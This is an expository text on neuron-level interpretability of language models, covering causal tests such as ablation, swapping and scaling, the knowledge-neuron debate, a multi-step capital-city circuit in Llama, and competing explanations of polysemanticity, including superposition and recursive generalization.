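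The pass rates on the input test look high partly because the test is lenient. An unrelated label would pass about half the time, and one that is too narrow would pass easily. If a neuron responds to all pets, five sentences about dogs should activate it more than five neutral sentences, so "dogs" would count as a faithful label. Replacing the neutral sentences with near misses, such as sentences about wolves or cats, would make this a minimal-pair test.

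A feature's top examples and the output tokens it promotes can also suggest different labels that are both correct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but whose output promotes words about war. Together, the two labels suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Its activations alone, however they were sampled, would not have shown that it promotes words about war.

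## Does the model use what the neuron responds to?

A neuron can respond reliably to French without affecting how the model handles French text. Its output vector may be tiny, another neuron may cancel its effect, or later layers may not read the direction it writes to. The model may also use the neuron for something narrower than its label suggests, such as predicting accented letters. Neither a heatmap nor a high F1 score can distinguish these cases. Researchers test how the model uses a neuron by changing its activation while the model runs and measuring how the output changes.

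The measured effect of removing a neuron depends on whether we compare scores or probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between "are" and "is", and a neuron adds 2 to the score of "are". If removing the neuron reduces the lead of "are" from 7 to 5, the probability of "are" falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%. If the lead falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%. The neuron contributes the same amount in both cases, so the change in scores describes its contribution better. The change in probability is more useful for judging whether that contribution affected the answer.

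### Removing the neuron

The simplest causal test is zero ablation. The researcher runs a prompt normally, runs it again with the neuron's activation set to zero, and compares the outputs.

Zero may be far from the neuron's usual activation. Neuron D in the earlier grid had an activation close to 5 on every word, so the later layers were trained with its nearly constant contribution present. Removing that contribution could damage predictions on any text, even though D provides almost no information about the sentence. Mean ablation avoids this problem by replacing the activation with its average over some reference text. D's activation would go from 5.0 to perhaps 4.9, and the predictions would barely change.

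Replacing a neuron's activation with its average also causes problems. A neuron that is at 0 on half of all tokens and at 10 on the rest has an average of 5, a value it never takes. The average also depends on the reference text. If every sentence in that text has a plural subject, the average of a plural-subject neuron still indicates "plural", so replacing its activation with that average removes nothing. When zeros and averages give different results, the neuron's constant contribution may be the reason. Arora and colleagues repeated their verb-agreement tests on unpaired sentences with zeros instead of averages, and their overall results held.

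A researcher can ablate the chosen neurons or everything except them. Arora and colleagues measure both. Let m be the lead of the correct verb, and let ∅ stand for the model with all the units under study held at their averages:

faithfulness = (m(only the chosen neurons run normally) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(only the chosen neurons are averaged) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

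A perfect set of neurons has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the lead is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything averaged. If the lead is 3.6 when only the chosen neurons run normally, their faithfulness is 0.9, so they can produce 90% of the lead on their own. If the lead is 1 when only the chosen neurons are averaged, their completeness is 0.25, so the rest of the model can produce a quarter of the lead without them.

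### When other components compensate

If two neurons both detect plural subjects and either is enough to produce "are", ablating one changes nothing. The researcher has to ablate both to see that the model uses them. Testing every pair is impractical because a layer of 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs. Researchers usually pick groups with a score such as activation times gradient instead.

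Later neurons can also hide the effect by responding to the change. Suppose a neuron adds 4 units in the direction of "are", other components add 2, and a later neuron subtracts half of the total, leaving 3. Without the first neuron, the later one subtracts 1 from 2, leaving 1. The ablation therefore shows a drop of 2, although the neuron had contributed 4.

To measure the neuron's direct effect, the researcher repeats the ablation while holding the later neuron at its original activation. The later neuron still subtracts 3, so the final amount is −1 and the drop is the full 4. Stolfo and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to study entropy neurons, holding the final rescaling fixed.

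Because other parts of the model can compensate for an ablated neuron, an ablation that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model ignores the neuron. A large effect is better evidence that the model uses the neuron, but it may not use it for the proposed property, since an ablation that damages predictions everywhere will also damage them on French. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the damage is concentrated on French text, as it was for Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron in the smallest model.

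### Swapping and scaling activations

To apply Huang and colleagues' swapping test to a plural-subject neuron, the researcher runs "The parents" and "The parent", then reruns the first prompt with the neuron's activation from the second. If x is the first prompt and x′ the second, the neuron's share of the difference is

share = (m(x) − m(x with the activation from x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′))

Suppose "are" leads by 4 on the plural prompt and trails by 4 on the singular one. If the swap reduces the lead from 4 to 3, the neuron accounts for one eighth of the difference between the two prompts.

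Swapping has two advantages over ablation. The new activation is one that the neuron really produces, and the hypothesis predicts which way the output should move. But if the two inputs differ in more than one way, a swap can't show which difference the neuron carries. "The parents" and "The car", for example, differ in both number and subject matter. The combination of activations may also be unnatural, with one neuron signalling a singular subject while hundreds of others signal a plural one. This may be partly why Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that changed the answer as expected.

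Swapping many neurons at once has much larger effects. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an informal LessWrong post, compares prompts that lead to "Austin" or "Sacramento" and ranks neurons by their change in activation between prompts times the gradient. Steering with the top 100 neurons shifted the score by 11.06 and flipped the prediction, while steering with random neurons shifted it by only 0.05. Random neurons are a weak control, though, because the ranking already favours neurons with a strong effect on the score. A stronger control would use the top 100 neurons for an unrelated choice.

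Scaling multiplies the activation by a number α. Setting α to 0 is zero ablation, and a negative α reverses the activation's sign. The researcher tries a range of values for α and plots how the output changes.

Extreme scaling can make an unimportant neuron look decisive. Suppose a neuron normally adds 0.1 to the score of "Texas", which trails "Austin" by 3. Multiplying its activation by 40 raises its contribution to 4 and makes "Texas" the answer. This shows that the neuron's output vector raises the score of "Texas", but at its normal activation the neuron has little effect on the answer. A very large output vector also dominates the residual stream, so the next normalisation step shrinks everything else. The researcher should report the smallest change in α that alters the answer and check whether the neuron ever reaches the resulting activation on ordinary text.

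Scaling also has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero on the prompt. The researcher has to set such a neuron's activation to a fixed value instead, as Radford and colleagues did with their sentiment unit.

### Reading the output weights

A researcher can also predict a neuron's effect without running the model. Let W_U be the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the vocabulary. The product

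s = W_U · w_out

gives one number for each token. If s is 0.5 for "review" and the neuron's activation is 4, the neuron directly adds 2 to the score of "review", leaving aside the final normalisation. A negative activation reverses the effect, so the tokens at the bottom of the list are then the ones the neuron promotes.

This calculation includes only the direct path from the neuron to the vocabulary. In a 32-layer model, many later layers read the output of a neuron in layer 5 and may turn it into something else. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, describes a learned feature whose top tokens were almost all forms of "green". It connected to later features that dealt with green as a code in web design, such as "#6dbe5b", and predicted the next digits of such codes. Another feature for green connected to later features for colour names in many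 languages, including one that promoted the word "green". The list of top tokens would have been misleading for the first feature, and the same can happen with a neuron's list.

The method also misses entropy neurons, which barely affect any token's score directly. It is most reliable in the last few layers, where little computation remains between the neuron and the output. Even there, it shows only what the neuron does when active, so the researcher still needs the heatmap to see when it activates.

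### Do the input and output fit together?

A detector's output should make sense given the property it fires on, but it doesn't have to repeat the input. A plural-subject neuron could reasonably promote "are", or write a signal that later neurons use to promote "are". The researcher should write down the expected effect before testing it, to avoid inventing an explanation to fit whatever result appears.

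The weights give a first indication. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what gated neurons read with what they write in 12 models. Let g be a neuron's gate reading and r = w_in · x its other reading. The neuron adds Swish(g) · r · w_out to the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the same reading taken after the neuron has written is

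r_new = r · (1 + Swish(g) · (w_in · w_out))

When Swish(g) is 1 and w_in · w_out is 0.3, the neuron strengthens a reading of 2 to 2.6 and a reading of −2 to −2.6. Gerstner and Schütze call this effect enrichment. If w_in · w_out is −0.3 instead, the neuron weakens the same readings to 1.4 and −1.4, which they call depletion.

They sort neurons into six classes by the cosine between the output vector and each set of reading weights. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They count two vectors as aligned if the cosine is beyond 0.5 in either direction. That is a loose threshold for "the same direction", but chance would almost never produce it, since random vectors with 3,000 entries typically have cosines of about 0.02. This table shows one neuron of each class from OLMo-7B:

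| Class | Output vector and "in" weights | Output vector and gate weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | aligned | promotes "review" when the stream already points towards "review" |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | near right angles | promotes "well" after "Oh" |
| Depletion | opposed | aligned | the "again" neuron described earlier |
| Conditional depletion | opposed | near right angles | promotes "these" when the stream points towards "today" or "nowadays" |
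| Proportional change | near right angles | aligned | promotes "when" if the stream points to time words but not to "when" |
| Orthogonal output | near right angles | near right angles | promotes "there" after "here or" |

The input and output of the "these" neuron fit together, but the connection is not obvious. Its input might suggest the label "the present day", while its output promotes "these". The link is that English speakers often say "these days" to mean "nowadays". The "review" and "well" neurons are easier to understand because each responds to and promotes the same concept.

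In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they also read, and the share reached half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the typical neuron tended towards enrichment in the early and middle layers and towards depletion in the last few. Few neurons wrote exactly what they read, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that many add something related, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland".

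In most neurons, the gate and "in" weight vectors are nearly at right angles, but both can still respond to the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). Half of the plane has a positive dot product with either one of these vectors, but only a quarter has a positive dot product with both. A neuron that uses both weight vectors to detect a concept can therefore be more selective. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

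The classes come from weights alone, and Gerstner and Schütze left ablations to future work. They also chose the six example neurons from the last layers for their unusually clear output tokens. Their explanations of these neurons are good hypotheses to test with ablations, but may not apply to neurons with less clear output tokens.

Evidence about a neuron's use can also correct its label. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated each neuron's contribution to the answer. The automatic label for the negative pole of one neuron in layer 28 described years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents and history. The size of that neuron's contribution almost perfectly separated sums ending in 7 from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.990. The label "numbers ending in 7" fits both the years and the sums.

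Searching so many neurons could have produced such a match by chance, so Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that tracked remainders after division by numbers other than 10. For divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. This result makes a chance match unlikely, although the contributions are estimates from gradients.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

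Researchers have argued most about causal tests that involve facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) claimed that a handful of MLP neurons in BERT express a fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. BERT fills in blanks, so they gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ____". Their dataset had 27,738 facts and about nine wordings for each type of fact.

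For each prompt, they scored each neuron's contribution to the probability of the correct answer using integrated gradients, with 20 steps from zero to the neuron's normal activation. They selected neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those shared by most wordings of the fact. This last step was meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words, and it left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact out of the model's 36,864.

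Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues instead used the activation itself as the score for choosing neurons, zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

The average activations explain the difference:

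| Text | Neurons chosen by contribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Mentions only the first part | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons with the strongest activations were strongly active on every prompt. They would have had the darkest colours on a heatmap of prompts about Ireland, but they hardly affected the answer.

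Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, replied by applying the same procedure to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and BERT had to choose between "those" and "that". The procedure found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". It identified the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those" and for none they paired with "this" or "that".

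Niu and colleagues conclude that the plural neuron follows which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. Setting the neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words that the search hadn't used, such as "several" and "both", which is consistent with detecting grammatical number. But the probability of "scattered" fell too, and that word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it occurs more often with plurals.

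They also found that the change in probability was rarely large enough to change the answer. Editing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices in the grammar tests. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which this kind of edit produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

The two sets of numbers are compatible. If the correct answer has a probability of 80%, a 29% fall leaves it at about 57%, which still makes it the most likely answer. Dai and colleagues showed that the neurons contribute to the answer, and Niu and colleagues showed that the rest of the model usually determines it. Compensation could make the neurons look less important than they are, but even then they wouldn't be the only place the fact is stored.

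Niu and colleagues go further and argue that what MLP neurons store isn't knowledge, because an edit doesn't extend to equivalent statements. Their evidence comes from ROME, a method that changes an MLP layer's weights instead of single activations. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model named Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling that city the capital of Canada. But a model might store the two directions of a fact separately. In that case, the result shows that ROME changed something narrower than the fact, not that the neurons play no part in recalling it.

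The method finds whichever neurons matter for the prompts it is given. Prompts about capitals lead to "knowledge neurons", and prompts about "these" and "those" lead to "number neurons", so the labels need their own tests. For the neurons linked to Dublin, the two most strongly activating texts that Dai and colleagues list both contain the words "capital and largest city of Ireland". The neurons may therefore respond to that phrase, to capitals in general or to the fact about Dublin. Prompts about the capital of France, or about Dublin's river, would help decide between these explanations.

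### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues combined several of these tests in a study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model can answer this one by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They placed "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply so that the next token would be the answer.

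For each question, they used RelP with a zero baseline to estimate every neuron's contribution to the sum of the model's five highest token scores. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the sum. A neuron that raises all five scores equally gets a high contribution but doesn't affect which of the five tokens ranks highest, so the contributions only suggest which neurons to test.

They also removed 12 neurons by hand, each from a different layer between 2 and 23. These neurons had appeared for every dataset studied, at many token positions, and were always active, so they didn't seem to provide information about any particular task. A zero baseline inflates the scores of such neurons because it counts their whole constant activation. Removing them makes sense for finding out how the model answers this question, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant, and ablating them might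 do a great deal of damage.

On the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose automatic labels seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups. The groups matched the steps that an earlier Anthropic study had found in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons. They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4, with one number for each group:

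| Group | Neurons | Layers | Effect on the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | changed |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | no change |
| Dallas | 2 | 0–5 | changed |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | changed to capitals of other states |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | changed |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | changed |

Arora and colleagues report that each change matched the group's supposed role. The Texas result is the most informative because suppressing two neurons removed the particular state but kept the model's tendency to name a state capital. General damage to the model would be unlikely to do that.

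The "State" group may have failed because other neurons also represent the idea of a state. Or that idea may be unnecessary, since "Dallas" and "capital" might be enough to lead to Austin. Or the labels may be wrong. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and it measured only the top answer, so it could have missed smaller changes in probability.

The positive results also call for some caution. The 23 neurons are about 9% of the 257, and Arora and colleagues chose them because their labels fitted the proposed explanation. Some labels fit the neurons only loosely: one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "Say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Scaling activations by a factor of up to 4 in either direction may also push some of them outside their normal range. A good control would apply the same factors to equally influential neurons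 from the other 234.

The evidence for neuron 8079 in layer 23 is stronger. Its negative pole had the highest contribution in the "Say a capital" group, and its label describes the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled this neuron alone on all 50 questions, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. In most examples, scaling it could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

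This result doesn't depend on extreme values, since the activation never exceeded twice its normal size or changed sign. The neuron's effect also matches what it responds to, because it responds where a capital is about to be named, and changing it affects whether the model names one. Neuronpedia shows the same change with learned features on a similar Dallas prompt, where suppressing the "capital" step changes the answer to Texas.

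But all 50 questions are about state capitals, so the neuron's role could be broader than its label. It might help the model move from a place to any city connected with it, or from any intermediate result to the final answer. Scaling the neuron on "What is the largest city in the state containing Dallas?" and "What is the currency of the country containing Lyon?" would help distinguish these possibilities.

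## Why do single neurons often respond to unrelated things?

The strongest activations of neuron 8079 fitted one label, so Arora and colleagues had a definite claim to test. For many neurons, no single label fits. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples from ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds, and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists usually call this kind of response mixed selectivity.

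A neuron may respond to several things because the model has more features than neurons, because its features don't line up with its neurons, or because two features came to share the neuron by chance during training. It may also respond to a single thing that the researcher hasn't recognised. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, and even to the same neuron.

### More features than neurons

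If a model represents more features than it has neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this argument from counting alone. The argument doesn't show whether a model can represent the extra features and still distinguish them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that very small networks can. They trained each network to compress a list of n features, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then recover the original:

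h = W · x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

Each feature x_i is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in h. The matrix Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns exchanged, reads each feature back along the same direction. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i · (x_i − x_i′)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

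With five features and two dimensions, the network's solution depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

Networks without the final ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions. For these, the loss behaves roughly like

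L ≈ Σ_i I_i · (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j · (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second sum measures interference, which occurs when two directions aren't at right angles, so the presence of one feature changes the reading of the other. Without ReLU, representing an extra feature never lowers the first sum by more than it raises the second.

ReLU makes some of the interference free. If feature i is the only one present, and at full strength, the second sum becomes

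Σ_{i≠j} I_j · ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

A negative dot product now causes no error, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one. For example, five features can be represented by vectors arranged in a regular pentagon, each with squared length 1.45 and a bias of −0.45. If one feature is at 1 and the others are at 0, its reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its dot product with each neighbour is 1.45 · cos 72° ≈ 0.45, which the bias cancels, and its dot products with the other two are negative, so all five readings are correct. However, a feature at 0.5 gives a reading of only about 0.28.

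The pentagon fails when several features are present at once. If two non-neighbouring features are both at 1, their readings fall to zero and the reading for the feature between them rises to 0.45. With five features at 90% sparsity, such errors are rare because two or more features are present in only 8% of inputs. At 80% sparsity, this rises to 26% of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues also studied networks with one dimension for two features. Such a network can represent either feature and drop the other, or represent both, one as +1 and the other as −1. If it represents both, they cancel when they occur together, so the network loses the combination. As the researchers varied the features' sparsity and relative importance, the best option switched abruptly, which they compare to a phase change in physics. A gated neuron could also use opposite signs to represent two unrelated features, one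 with positive activations and the other with negative ones.

#### Three features on two neurons

An invented example shows what superposition would do to a heatmap. Two neurons with activations h1 and h2 carry three features. Feature A produces the activations (1, 0), B produces (0, 1), and C produces (0.7, 0.7). When several features are present, their activations add. The next layer reads them with

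A: ReLU(h1 − h2)

B: ReLU(h2 − h1)

C: 2.5 · ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

The last column of this table shows the squared error summed over the three readings. A correct reading is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Features present | Activations | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
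| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 8.25 |
| A and C | (1.7, 0.7) | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| B and C | (0.7, 1.7) | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| A, B and C | (1.7, 1.7) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 27 |

The reading is correct when only one feature is present. When A and B are both present, the reading shows a strong C and no A or B. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, A and B occur together in one of every 10,000 inputs on average.

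The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and ignore C, which produces an error of 1 whenever C is present. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, the average error is 0.01 when ignoring C and about 0.002 when sharing the neurons. At 10%, the averages are 0.1 and about 0.21. Sharing is better only when each feature is present in less than about 5% of inputs.

The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both A and C. Its activation is 1 on A alone, 0.7 on C alone, and 1.7 when both are present. In a million tokens, about 100 have both, so a list of the neuron's top 20 passages would contain only these cases. The list could also mislead a reader into concluding that the neuron detects the combination of A and C, rather than each one separately.

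#### From toy models to real layers

Larger layers have far more room for overlapping directions. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with d. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.008. If 100 other features are present at the same strength as the one being measured, and their overlaps with it are random in sign, they change the measurement by only about 8%.

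These calculations show that superposition can work, but not that language models use it. In the toy model, the features are independent and the only task is to recover them. The model also applies no nonlinearity directly to the compressed list h, whereas an MLP applies one to each neuron. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

It is also hard to say how many features a real model has. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, which they admit is slightly circular. Under a narrower definition, a model might have no more features than neurons.

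### Features that don't line up with neurons

A neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has enough neurons for all of them. Suppose feature P produces the activations (1, 0.5) and feature Q produces (0.5, 1). Both neurons respond to both features, so a heatmap of either would show a mixture. The next layer can still recover them exactly:

P = (h1 − 0.5 · h2) / 0.75

Q = (h2 − 0.5 · h1) / 0.75

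If both features are present, the activations are (1.5, 1.5), and each formula gives 1. No combination of features causes an error, unlike in the example with A, B and C.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats this mismatch as the basic cause of polysemanticity. Its example is a three-dimensional space in which "noun", "singular" and "animal" each have an axis. Describing the same points with different axes changes their coordinates, and a single coordinate may then vary with several of the concepts.

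That argument fits the residual stream better than it fits MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis. ReLU also limits which features can share a neuron. If features produce no negative activations, two features at right angles can't share a neuron, because the products in their dot product can't cancel. P and Q can share neurons only because their directions overlap. Gated neurons don't have this limit because their activations can be negative. For example, the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) are at right angles and use both neurons.

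A change of coordinates can distinguish a mismatch from superposition. For P and Q, two new units, each responding to one feature, can replace the two mixed neurons. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the same number of new units cannot give each feature its own unit.

### Accidents of training

Training starts from random weights, so a neuron may begin by responding slightly to two unrelated features and keep responding to both. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. They studied it in models with at least as many neurons as features, where every feature could have had its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, summarises their work. It reports that random initial weights can pull several features towards the same neuron, and that noise or a penalty favouring sparse representations can then keep them there. Lecomte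 and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

Features can share a neuron by chance even when a layer has more neurons than features. Suppose each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one. Avoiding most collisions would take many thousands of neurons. In real training, the assignment isn't random like this, since the loss can push features onto separate neurons. But that push may be weak if two features rarely occur together, because sharing a neuron then adds little to the loss.

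This mechanism doesn't require a shortage of neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) also concludes from Lecomte and colleagues' work that initial weights can place a neuron near several concepts even when the network has enough capacity. A wider layer should have fewer accidental collisions and less need for superposition, so if polysemanticity falls as width increases, we can't tell from that which change caused it.

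### Evidence from two-word phrases

A neuron with several meanings is therefore weak evidence of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires two things to establish superposition: evidence that the features' directions overlap, and evidence that a specified method can recover the features from the activations. To show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, researchers must recover more features than neurons. Neuron labels don't establish the features' directions or how many features there are.

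Gurnee and colleagues found some of the best evidence for superposition in language models by studying two-word phrases. A model has to treat "social security" as a unit because its meaning doesn't follow from "social" and "security" alone. There are also many such phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and if only one in 10,000 were a useful phrase, there would be 250,000 of them. Each phrase is rare, and two of them seldom end at the same token. The toy model benefits most from superposition under these conditions.

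Gurnee and colleagues found that their phrase neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. They concluded from this that the early layers of Pythia models represent many features through sparse combinations of neurons.

Suppose one neuron has an activation h1 of 1 on "social security", "blood pressure" and "prime minister", while another has an activation h2 of 1 on "social security", "hard drive" and "birth rate". A later neuron that computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) would fire only on "social security". A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 11.4 billion groups of three, so combinations could cover far more phrases than single neurons could.

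Shabalin and Piotrowski's later results on 1,500 phrases in gated models are consistent with this. The neurons they selected almost never fired on the target phrase in the passage that activated each neuron most strongly.

These results fit superposition better than accidents of training. Accidents would explain why two phrases share a neuron, but not why groups of neurons pick out one phrase. The results still fall short of the strict standard, because they don't show that a layer holds more recoverable phrases than it has neurons. Even 1,500 phrases are fewer than the neurons in one layer of a modern model, so in principle each phrase could have had its own neuron.

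### Concepts the observer lacks

A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may be responding to one thing that the researcher has missed. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example from physics. Someone who has never heard of entropy, a measure of disorder, studies a neuron that tracks it. The neuron becomes more active both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the person concludes that it is polysemantic.

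The measurement method can produce the same mistake. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will fire on passages about rivers and about loans. A test that compares the passages' meanings will count two concepts, although the neuron responds to one word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) identifies this problem in measures of superposition and proposes a way to quantify it for individual MLP neurons. The earlier studies of polysemanticity that it reviews hadn't checked whether the inputs shared a word form.

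*Neurons Speak in Ranges* uses a broader measure, counting a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% with the highest activations for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of their top neurons, compared with the 30% expected if the two lists were chosen at random. Many of the shared neurons may respond to film reviews in general, and neurons that are always active would also qualify.

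*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), a mathematical study of toy networks, avoids this uncertainty by using input features that are independent and don't interact. A neuron that combines such features is certainly polysemantic, whereas with ordinary text or photographs nobody knows for certain that the features are unrelated.

#### The cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the most ambitious version of this explanation on 15 October 2026. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says the field misread its best-known examples of polysemanticity, including some he had helped find.

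One of these was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the images again to see what they might have in common, and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*. He also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

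Further images support the new label. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These images are useful tests because a cat-or-car detector would not respond to flames or pool tables, and an animal-face detector would respond to the dobermann.

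Cammarata withdraws a second example. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. If he is right, the circuit lacks an essential part of superposition, because storing a feature in neurons that also represent something else is useful only if something later separates the two.

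#### Recursive generalization

Some neurons respond to things that share no single property. Cammarata describes one that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern, extends to a related one, and then extends from there.

Each step in the chain makes sense, but the two ends may look unrelated. A reader who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" in the neuron's top passages would probably call it polysemantic. On Cammarata's account, they share a neuron because "diy" links them. On the superposition account, the network instead puts unrelated features in the same neuron because they rarely occur at the same time.

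He gives other examples where a better tool revealed the connection. One neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated text, but the next word there was often "boat". The tool had missed this pattern because it analyzed only earlier text.

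Cammarata blames much of the remaining disorder in InceptionV1 on its architecture. He and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He then retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and says that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, and didn't mix unrelated things.

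The experiment with size is his best evidence against superposition in this network, because a shortage of neurons should have led more of them to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. But someone has to judge whether the things are unrelated, and the method used to connect cats and cars through "V shape" might be able to connect almost anything.

### Objections to recursive generalization

People are good at finding connections after the fact. Clock faces and combination locks both have dials, and one could include the tall birds by comparing their legs to clock hands. A chain of associations is even easier to construct than a common property, because each link needs to connect only two things. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, the two annotators sometimes both found a pattern in a set of random sentences.

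Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis.

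A control could measure how much of the apparent connection between a neuron's responses comes from the observer. Judges would rate how closely two groups of passages are related, without knowing whether the groups came from the same neuron or from different neurons with equally coherent responses. If they rated both kinds of pairs as equally related, the connections they saw would not help explain why one neuron responds to both groups.

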